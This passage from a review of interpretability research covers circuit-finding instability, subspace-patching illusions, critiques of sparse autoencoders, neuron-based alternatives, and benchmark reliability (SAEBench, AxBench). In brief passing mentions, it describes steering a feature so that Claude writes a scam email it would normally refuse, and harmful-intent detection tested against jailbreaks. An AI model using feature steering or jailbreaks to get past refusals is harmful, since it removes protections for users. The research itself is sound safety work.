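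These numbers do not directly measure the stability of Wang and colleagues' circuit, because they found it by hand. The index also counts every connection equally, so a core of connections could stay stable while those around it change. Méloux and colleagues are also cautious about the cause. Results would be expected to vary if several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, but small samples and rough approximations can also make them vary.

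### An illusion, or a fact about geometry

Patching a whole head or layer may be too coarse, because a single property often corresponds to a direction that combines many activations. Subspace patching changes activations only along such a direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that subspace patching can make a variable appear to be in a place the model does not use.

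Their simplest example is a network that copies a number *x* to its output. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit carries the number to the output, because the first has a weight of zero and the second is zero for every input. When the input is 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1). Patching in the value from input 5 along the direction that combines the first two units equally changes them to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the correct output for input 5, even though the patch doesn't change the third unit. The patch works because it uses the difference between the inputs in the first unit to make the second unit nonzero.

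Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, on the task with names. They trained one direction in the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and another in the residual stream, through which information about the names has to pass. Both directions should carry the position of the repeated name. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

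| Activations patched | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Along the trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Along only the part that later computation can use | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, patching the direction, patching only the part of it that can influence the output, and patching the entire activation have similar effects. In the MLP, removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output eliminates most of the effect, and patching the entire MLP slightly helps the model. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they still found a direction that worked, with an even stronger effect, so this method, like guided backpropagation, can produce seemingly valid results from a null model.

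Makelov and colleagues showed that in many layers a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to a change along one direction, and that this change stops working without the part of it that cannot affect the output. An edit can therefore create a new route to the false answer in a layer that never held the true one, which offers an explanation for the result of Hase and colleagues.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defended the method that had found the direction, which several of them had developed. They applied the same test to the third unit of the small network, which carries the signal. Part of that direction also cannot affect the output, but when that part is removed, patching 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the right answer. They argued that the supposed illusions are ordinary facts about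 how networks represent information. They also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak, because the patch in the MLP changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, while they regularly saw rates around 85% in their own work.

The objection to the test is sound, and Makelov and colleagues had partly anticipated it. They noted that the labels in the small network depend on the choice of coordinates, and admitted that the true explanation has no settled definition. They also addressed the low rate, arguing that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that shifts the preference by nearly half matters even if it rarely changes the answer. The experiment with random weights does not depend on the disputed test and is the best reason to doubt that a successful patch in an MLP reveals something the MLP learned. Both sides agree that such directions are likely to be common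 but disagree about whether finding one explains anything.

### What reviewers could have caught

The mistaken inference about stored facts was probably avoidable. Meng and colleagues already had the patching method, the editing method and results from many layers, but they compared averages over many facts. A reviewer could have asked whether the patching and editing results also matched for individual facts. Reviewers had a reason to ask, because Meng and colleagues conjectured in the paper that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit cannot show which layer held the fact before. A paper that both locates and edits facts is more striking than one that does only one of these, so publication incentives may have contributed to the mistake. But Hase and colleagues cite more than a dozen earlier papers that used edits or similar interventions to confirm a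 location, and reviewers may well have shared the assumption that this works.

Wang and colleagues reported their circuit's backup heads, its failed completeness test and a simpler rival circuit in the main text, and said in the abstract that gaps remained. The ICLR reviewers could read all of this, and the conference accepted the paper. The reviewers could also have noticed that the paper describes connections between heads but tests whole heads. Miller and colleagues consider it clear that a circuit made of connections needs a test on connections, but they see no single right answer for most of the other choices in testing a circuit. The options they list multiply to 384 combinations, though not all are usable. A reviewer who asked for a different combination would have got a different score without learning which to believe. It would have helped more to state which causal question a score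 is meant to address.

Much of the trouble would remain even if nobody cared about publication. The backup heads are an example of the redundant pathways that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls overdetermination, and the paper cites exhaustive searches of toy models that found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. More data would reduce sampling noise but would not help researchers choose between two circuits that both work, though more varied interventions might. The dispute over subspaces also fits the view that the work is difficult, because the critics' own test turned out to be about as open to challenge as the method they criticised. The two sides overlapped, since Makelov and colleagues thank Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, for pushing back on their framing and helping to write parts of their paper.

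Researchers usually publish one circuit with one score. Méloux and colleagues found that papers seldom report bootstrap estimates of uncertainty, although the bootstrap is decades old and, for automatic methods, only requires running the same search again. Non-uniqueness does not explain this omission. Publication incentives might, because a single clean diagram is easier to publish than a hundred overlapping ones, but habit would produce the same omission, and these cases are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

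## Sparse autoencoder features and their baselines

The circuit for choosing a name consists of attention heads, and a head may do several unrelated jobs. Neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, also seemed to do several jobs, since they are often active on texts with nothing obvious in common. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find parts that are easier to interpret, and from 2023 much of the field's effort went into them. Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labelled examples, so it might reveal a concept that nobody had thought to look for.

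### How an SAE splits up activations

The method rests on the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network can represent more concepts than it has activations in a layer, because each concept gets its own direction and only a few concepts are present at once. An SAE tries to recover these directions. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder holds one direction per feature and adds the active ones together to rebuild the original activations:

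z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here *x* is the list of activations for one token, *z* is the much longer list of feature strengths, and *f* is a function such as ReLU that helps to set most of them to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of all feature strengths)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a fixed limit on how many features may be active.

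Suppose a layer has two activations, (3, 4), and the SAE has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activations exactly with 3 units of the first direction and 4 of the second, or with 5 units of the third. The penalty on total strength favours the third direction, because 5 is less than 7. If the network uses that direction for legal language, the SAE has found a meaningful feature. But the training objective measures only the accuracy and total strength of the reconstruction, and does not depend on what the network does with the activations.

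To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the texts on which it is most active. An SAE may have tens of thousands of features or more, so they usually ask a language model to describe each feature and test the descriptions.

### Anthropic's claims and caveats

In October 2023, Anthropic researchers trained SAEs on a one-layer language model. They found features for DNA sequences, legal text and other recognisable subjects. A human rater scored the median feature 12 out of 14 for interpretability and the median neuron 0.

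In May 2024, Anthropic reported that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, then its mid-sized commercial model. The researchers trained three SAEs, the largest with about 34 million features, on activations from a middle layer. The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they forced it to a high value, Claude described itself as the bridge. Other features related to deception, flattery, bias, security flaws in code and biological weapons. When the researchers forced a feature for scam emails to a high value, the model wrote a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do.

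The researchers warned readers not to make too much of the existence of such features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A model trained on a lot of fiction needs some way to represent deceit. They also said their set of features was incomplete. Claude could list the London boroughs, for example, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them.

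These caveats concern what a feature means for safety. Later critics mostly asked whether SAE features are better than simpler alternatives, which striking examples cannot show.

### Harmful intent and the linear probe

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) from a Google DeepMind interpretability team compared SAEs with ordinary linear probes. They reasoned that a classifier using only a few SAE features should rely on the concepts that matter and ignore accidental patterns in the data, so it should work better on unfamiliar examples. They tested this in the open model Gemma 2 9B by trying to detect harmful intent, meaning whether a user is asking for help with something harmful.

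The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless instructions from another. The 3,850 test examples came from different collections. The researchers added jailbreaks, which are phrases designed to get round a model's refusals, to some of the harmful requests. They made other harmful requests harmless by adding instructions, such as asking only how many words the request contained. They used some of the jailbreaks only in the test.

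The linear probe, which reads all the activations, was nearly perfect even on the test set, and the best single SAE feature did worse. Classifiers with five or more features were nearly perfect on data like the training data, but they transferred to the test set less well than the linear probe. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suspected that their SAEs had seen too few real conversations and trained them further on chat, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A linear probe on the SAEs' reconstructed activations also did slightly worse than one on the originals, so part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information.

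The SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the training data. One of the best features for separating the two training collections responded to question marks, which showed that only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before comparing the methods, so the linear probe also benefited from the discovery.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached similar conclusions from 113 datasets. They tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of standard classifiers improved results, including under conditions that might favour SAEs, such as scarce data or wrong labels. The SAE probes did better on some datasets but brought no consistent gain. In one dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, many of the official labels were wrong, and a single SAE feature was about as accurate as those labels. But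 simpler methods, such as reading the texts that a linear probe scored highest, could also expose such problems.

Several readers objected that the harmful-intent experiment does not really test SAEs. In the comments on the post, Marks, who had used SAEs in earlier research, argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe. On this view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. Another commenter pointed out that a linear probe with clean labels is close to ideal for this task, whereas an SAE probe can use only the information that the reconstruction preserves. The model's concept of harm might also differ slightly from the dataset's, in which case an accurate SAE would score badly.

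Marks preferred a test in which a person reads the features and removes those that represent an irrelevant cue. In an earlier experiment, Marks and colleagues had removed gender from a classifier that predicted professions from biographies, without any data that separated gender from profession, which a linear probe cannot do. But someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, and Marks accepted that the task had been easier than expected.

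Smith and colleagues had partly conceded the objection in the post, saying they had become less sure that even an ideal SAE should outperform a linear probe. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that SAEs find the wrong concepts. A linear probe is still the better starting point for a developer who wants to detect harmful requests and has labelled examples, and it takes far less compute to train.

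The team had released SAEs for Gemma and invested heavily in the method, so the findings counted against its own work. It published them on a web forum as a set of notes that it did not consider a good fit for a paper. The forum's moderators promoted the post, partly because it reported negative results. Without the forum, the experiment might have stayed inside the company. A member of the team said the experiment was only one of several reasons for losing confidence in SAEs.

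### Features from networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with a null model, much as Adebayo and colleagues had done for saliency maps. They trained SAEs on open language models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread, and on the models with their original weights from before training. As a control, they fed the trained models fresh random noise in place of each token, so that the input for a given word was different each time.

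For each SAE, they sampled 100 features. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 wrote a description of each feature, then used it to classify whether the feature was active on marked words in further examples. In the largest model they tested, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control's scores stayed close to chance. The usual measures of reconstruction were also more similar between trained and random networks than between either and the control.

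Random networks can do well on this test because text has structure. Even with random weights, a network tends to produce similar activations each time it processes the word "violin", so an SAE can learn a "violin" feature that is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. The standard score doesn't capture this difference because it measures only how well a description fits a feature.

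Heap and colleagues note that the result counts against the score, not against SAE features in general. The result also depends on model size. Random networks scored relatively low among the smaller models, and in a similar comparison in Anthropic's 2023 study, the scores did separate a trained one-layer model from a random one. Anthropic's researchers had run the right control, but its reassuring result did not carry over to larger models. This fits the view that the subject is difficult, since a careful team did check. Incentives or habit may explain why Heap and colleagues still had to argue for making random baselines routine, even though the basic version only requires training a second SAE.

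### Known features and frozen directions

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so nobody can count how many an SAE has found. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead used artificial activations whose features were known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point by adding up about 20 of them. They then gave each SAE exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, though nobody knows either number for a real model.

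When all the true features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variation in the data but recovered almost none of the features (3 out of 3,200 for one design). The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one data point in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the others recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of which were among the most common.

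If real SAEs behave the same way, they may miss rare concepts, which could include the ones that matter most for safety. The London boroughs missing from Anthropic's SAE also suggest this. But the artificial features occur independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text, and TopK succeeded in the simpler version, so failure is not inevitable. Korznikov and colleagues also note that, according to much earlier work in mathematics, problems of this kind can have several equally good solutions, so some of the difficulty comes from the task itself.

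For real activations, the researchers built three baselines by keeping part of an SAE at or near its random starting values. In the first, the decoder's directions never change. In the second, each direction may turn by at most 37 degrees from its starting point. In the third, the encoder's weights stay random, and training adjusts only the decoder and the thresholds at which features become active. The table gives results for one SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier that reads a single feature, where guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing feature values can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language its people speak.

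| Test | Fully trained | Random decoder | Decoder turns up to 37° | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.852 | 0.570 | 0.785 | 0.475 |
| Probing accuracy | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.659 | 0.638 |
| Editing score | 0.720 | 0.554 | 0.728 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for automatic interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. That conclusion somewhat overstates how well the baselines did. The probing and editing figures come from two different baselines, each the best on that task. When the researchers compared fully trained SAEs with every baseline on two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variation, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

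The baselines are also less random than they sound. When only the decoder is fixed, the encoder still learns when each feature should be active, which is what the automatic descriptions cover. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. A direction that can turn by 37 degrees can also move some way towards a real feature. But limiting the turn to about 18 degrees lowered the editing score only from 0.728 to 0.681.

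The editing test may not distinguish good SAEs from bad ones at all in some models. Its score averages success in changing the chosen fact and success in leaving others unchanged, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On Llama, a baseline that explained none of the variation in the activations scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. Such a test cannot show that an SAE has learned anything, as Korznikov and colleagues argue, but it also cannot show that random directions are just as good. They describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method, and their full results support this narrower claim better than they support the claims in the abstract.

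ICLR 2026 accepted the paper by Heap and colleagues, and ICML lists *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* in its 2026 programme. As with the saliency test in 2018, conferences accepted critical results that came with a general test of a popular method. The gap between the abstract and the appendix suggests that critics also have reasons to state their findings as strongly as they can.

### Steering and an attempt on open models

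Steering means forcing a feature up or down to change a model's output, as Anthropic did with a Golden Gate Bridge feature. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering, simple baselines beat SAEs. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) traced part of this weakness to how features are chosen. Researchers usually pick a feature by the text that activates it, but a feature that is active on text about cooking does not necessarily make the model write about cooking.

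Arad and colleagues gave each feature two scores, one for the text that activates it and one for its effect on the output, and found that few features scored high on both. Leaving out features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective, which brought SAEs close to methods trained on labelled examples. Some negative results on steering may therefore be due to a poor choice of features. The finding is also a problem for safety claims, because a description based on when a "deception" feature is active may reveal little about how the feature affects the output.

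*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) tried to repeat Anthropic's main results with publicly available SAEs for Llama 3.1. It reproduced the basic results, finding recognisable features and steering the model with them. But steering was sensitive to the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. These problems may not affect Anthropic's own examples, which came from a different model and different SAEs. Outsiders cannot check those examples directly because the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet are not public.

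### The return to neurons

Much of the case for SAEs rested on a comparison with neurons, which seemed unreadable in 2023. Several groups now dispute this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers can describe a model's behaviour with about as few neurons as SAE features, and that using neurons doesn't require training a second network.

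*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) goes much further. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped discover some of the early examples that persuaded the field that networks pack unrelated concepts together, but now thinks researchers misread them. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of neurons had one main job when each neuron's positive and negative activations were counted separately. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

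Better tools and newer models may account for some of this change, but a looser idea of what counts as one job may also contribute. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". The link makes sense once someone points it out, but a determined reader could connect many unrelated texts in a similar way. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentage depends on where one sets such thresholds.

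A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer measurements. It studied another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of many specialised groups of neurons called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and another model used these descriptions to distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. Random transformers passed a similar kind of test in the study by Heap and colleagues. In a harder test, replacing a switched-off neuron with activations predicted from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

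In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons contribute to the output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when this neuron is active does not include "John", which is the same mismatch that Arad and colleagues found in SAE features. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, so the 1% figure does not mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning.

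In their study of safety applications, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE features faced much the same competition from trained classifiers in DeepMind's test. However, using neurons to steer models worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Labelled examples may not exist for these two tasks.

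These claims are only weeks old, and outsiders have just begun to test them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, praised the Goodfire work but noted that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to those laboratories' unpublished designs. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) checked the measurement of active neurons on 23 open models. Allowing the same 2.9% rise in error, the group found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

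The model that Tigges and colleagues studied was less sparse in this analysis, partly because they had left one always-active expert untouched. When inneratom-ai counted that expert and ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of its active neurons instead of about 8%, a modest correction. The number of neurons may matter more, since an explanation with 286,000 parts for a single token is hard to use even if every part is readable. The group has not yet tested the claim that 90% of neurons have one main function, but plans a labelling study to do so.

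## Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

While some researchers questioned whether SAEs were worth using, others kept proposing new designs and needed evidence that these were improvements. At first, they mostly measured how accurately an SAE could rebuild a model's activations with a given number of active features. Training already optimises something close to this, and an SAE with unlimited features could score perfectly without explaining anything, by giving every possible list of activations its own feature.

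### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, assembled eight measures and applied them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs.

| Measure | What the score reflects |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model's description of a feature predicts which texts activate it |
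| Sparse probing | How well one, two or five features detect a labelled concept, such as the language of a text |
| Feature absorption | How often a feature has unexplained gaps, such as a "starts with S" feature that misses some words starting with S |
| RAVEL | Whether changing features can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, and leave its language alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features can remove knowledge of biology and leave other knowledge intact |
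| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few features can stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing a few features damages the classifier for one concept but not those for related concepts |

SCR turns the experiment in which Marks and colleagues removed gender from a classifier of professions into a score. Researchers train a classifier on biographies in which gender and profession always go together, so it learns to use both. They then remove the SAE features most associated with gender and test the classifier on biographies in which the two are unrelated:

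SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

Suppose the biased classifier is 60% accurate and an unbiased one is 90% accurate. If removing the features raises the biased classifier's accuracy to 69%, the score is 9/30, or 0.3. For TPP, researchers train one classifier per profession and remove the features that matter most to one of them. If the "nurse" classifier's accuracy falls by 20 percentage points and the others' accuracy falls by 4 on average, the score is 0.16. Both scores depend on how many features the researchers remove, which ranges from 2 to 500.

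The ranking of the designs depended on the measure. Matryoshka SAEs are trained to reconstruct the activations from nested groups of features, the largest of which contains all of them. They were slightly worse than the leading designs at reconstruction but beat the others by 30–40% on SCR and absorption. Their advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model, perhaps because a model of that size represents concepts such as professions only weakly.

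Papers proposing new designs soon cited these scores as evidence. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) uses five measures, including SCR and TPP, to evaluate a way of rescaling activations before training. It describes the measures as robust for models with under 2 billion parameters, although Karvonen and colleagues had doubts about SCR and TPP in Pythia-160M. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) cites gains on sparse probing, SCR and TPP as part of its evidence for a new training objective. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses SCR to test whether its features are useful for more than reconstruction. Its method consistently beat ordinary training on Pythia-160M, but on the larger Gemma 2 2B, ordinary training was slightly better for SAEs with up to about 110 active features, which covers much of the range researchers normally use.

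### An audit of the scores

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested five of SAEBench's eight measures. It also tested sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin co-wrote SAEBench and implemented its absorption measure, which the audit left out because that measure detects one specific fault.

The simplest test was to score the same SAE five times with different random seeds, so any difference between the scores is noise. If the standard deviation of a score is *s*, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of *s*√2. Five runs give only a rough estimate of *s*, so Chanin sets a cautious threshold of 3.93 *s* for treating a difference between two single runs as reliable. The table gives results for a public SAE with about 65,000 features, trained on Gemma 2 2B.

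| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

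TPP is worst at its usual setting of 10 features. The average score there is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.010, so the smallest reliable difference would be about 0.04, more than the score itself. Averaging over three runs of each SAE lowers the threshold to about 2.3 *s* by the audit's own formula, not to the 1.6 *s* that Chanin states.

In the second test, Chanin scored SAEs repeatedly during training. A good measure should rise as an SAE improves, and its scores should differ more between SAEs than they fluctuate between checkpoints. With 50 or more features removed, TPP fell during training for all four SAEs in the main comparison. SCR fell for two of the four even at its usual setting of 10 features. Chanin writes that this would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one. That overstates the result, because the calculation leaves out the first 100 million tokens of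 training. In a separate check, an SAE with random weights scored almost zero on both measures at their usual settings.

Chanin also trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, to imitate the small comparisons researchers often make. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded random variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. For nine scores, including SCR and TPP at their usual settings, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. Random picks would give three different winners 38% of the time, so this result only illustrates the problem. The variants may also be about equally good in ways that matter to users, in which case failing to separate them is not a flaw in the measure.

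The third test used SAEs of known quality. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) had introduced artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Unlike the features Korznikov and colleagues used, some of these depend on each other, so that a specific feature can be active only when a more general one is. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations and compared each measure's ranking of them with how well they recovered the true directions. For sparse probing with 16 features, the rank correlation was between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the kind of concept. For TPP at its usual setting, it was −0.03. For SCR, it was 0.65 with 10 features removed but −0.64 with 500, meaning that better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with 10 removed, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

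Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP. The case against TPP is strong, because at its usual setting it is very noisy and unrelated to the known quality. The evidence on SCR is more mixed, since its correlation of 0.65 is within the range for sparse probing. SCR's correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 on variants of the artificial data, but each figure comes from only five trained SAEs, and swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five changes the correlation by 0.1.

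The measures that Chanin prefers can miss errors in the features' directions. When Chanin shuffled a real SAE's decoder, so that each feature kept its activity but got another feature's direction, the scores for sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability hardly changed, because these measures depend only on when a feature is active. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero, and TPP and RAVEL also fell sharply. Without SCR and TPP, RAVEL would be the only one left of the six that depends on the directions, which researchers use to steer a model.

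Rescoring four SAEs five times took about 40 hours on one GPU and $30 of language model calls. Someone could have done this before the scores became standard evidence for new designs, and Karvonen and colleagues had already warned that some of the scores were noisy. The other tests were harder, since one needed realistic artificial data and the other took hundreds of hours of computing. Incentives or habit could explain the missing noise estimates, but the scores were hard to check against the truth because the true features of real models are unknown. ICML published SAEBench in 2025 and lists Chanin's audit in its 2026 programme. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which appeared six months after the audit, still uses two of the old measures, SCR and TPP.

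### The best of ten equal designs

Noise matters more when researchers try several designs and report the best. Suppose a researcher tests ten designs that are all exactly as good as the current one, and that random variation in the scores follows a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. The average of the ten scores should be close to the true value, but the expected value of the highest is

true value + 1.54 *s*

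On SCR with 10 features removed, the audit found an average score of 0.174 and a standard deviation of 0.008, so the best of the ten designs would score about 0.186, an apparent gain of 7%. On TPP with 50 features removed, the best would score about 0.126 instead of 0.094, an apparent gain of 34%. If the researcher also scores the current design once, all eleven designs are equally likely to score highest, so the current design has only a 1 in 11 chance of coming first. A search that finds no real improvement will therefore usually produce a "new best" anyway. If the researcher scores the winner again with a new seed, its expected score returns to the true value.

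The same thing can happen across a whole field, even if the attempts come from different laboratories and each tries only one design. The best score is expected to exceed the true value by 1.54 *s* with ten attempts and by 2.51 *s* with a hundred. Because a record can only rise, a chart of the best published scores would look like slow progress. Chanin's threshold of 3.93 *s* does not fully solve this, because it applies to two SAEs chosen in advance, and the best of ten should have to meet a higher threshold. The example also understates the noise, because its standard deviations come from rescoring one finished SAE and leave out the variation from training the same design again.

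A new design that wins on two models and at most levels of sparsity is less likely to have won by chance than one that wins a single comparison, so the published gains are probably not all luck. But papers seldom report how many designs were tried first, so readers cannot work out how large a gain to expect from chance alone.

### AxBench and the reply

SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with each other. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares them with other methods for detecting a concept in text and for steering a model to write about it. Its concepts, 500 for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, come from automatic descriptions of SAE features. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that contained it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary responses for contrast.

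In the steering test, another language model scored each answer separately from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an answer that mentions baseball in every sentence but ignores the instruction scores zero. Detection scores are AUCs, where random guessing would give 0.5.

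| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means, one of the simplest ways to find a concept's direction, subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It beat SAEs at both detecting concepts and steering. Prompting did too, by a much larger margin at steering. Linear probes and three other simple methods steered worse than SAEs, so the paper's subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", does not hold for every baseline. The best method that works on activations was ReFT-r1,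 which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper. They admit that the SAEs' poor results were partly due to poor feature descriptions. Choosing features with labelled examples fixed most of the problem for detection but did not help with steering.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied that SAEs could do much better with the right features and labels. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question with topics such as "baseball", and looked for SAE features whose activity predicted a tag. They dropped rare tags and, using a filter from Arad and colleagues, features with little effect on the output. They then kept the 50 best feature-tag matches from each forum. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. It still scored below prompting, but they consider that comparison unfair because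 developers train models to follow prompts.

The two papers used different concepts as well as different methods. Wu and colleagues sampled from thousands of automatic descriptions, which tests how well a typical labelled feature steers. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the features that best matched a common topic, which tests how well the best features steer. When they reran prompting on their own topics, its score also rose, which suggests that the topics were easier. They took the LoRA score from AxBench without rerunning it, so it's unclear whether SAEs would match LoRA on the same topics. Their method also needs labelled data, so it loses part of the advantage SAEs have over ordinary classifiers.

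They also write that AxBench used a single steering strength for all features, whereas they chose one for each. This difference may not exist, because Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for every concept.

Some of the improvement is probably real. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their method on one layer and seven forums, then tested it on a second layer and four more forums. The features they selected steered better than random ones even with the original automatic descriptions, so better labels cannot fully explain the improvement. The two papers are compatible if most SAE features steer badly but labelled data can identify a minority that steer fairly well.

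### Arguments over benchmarks

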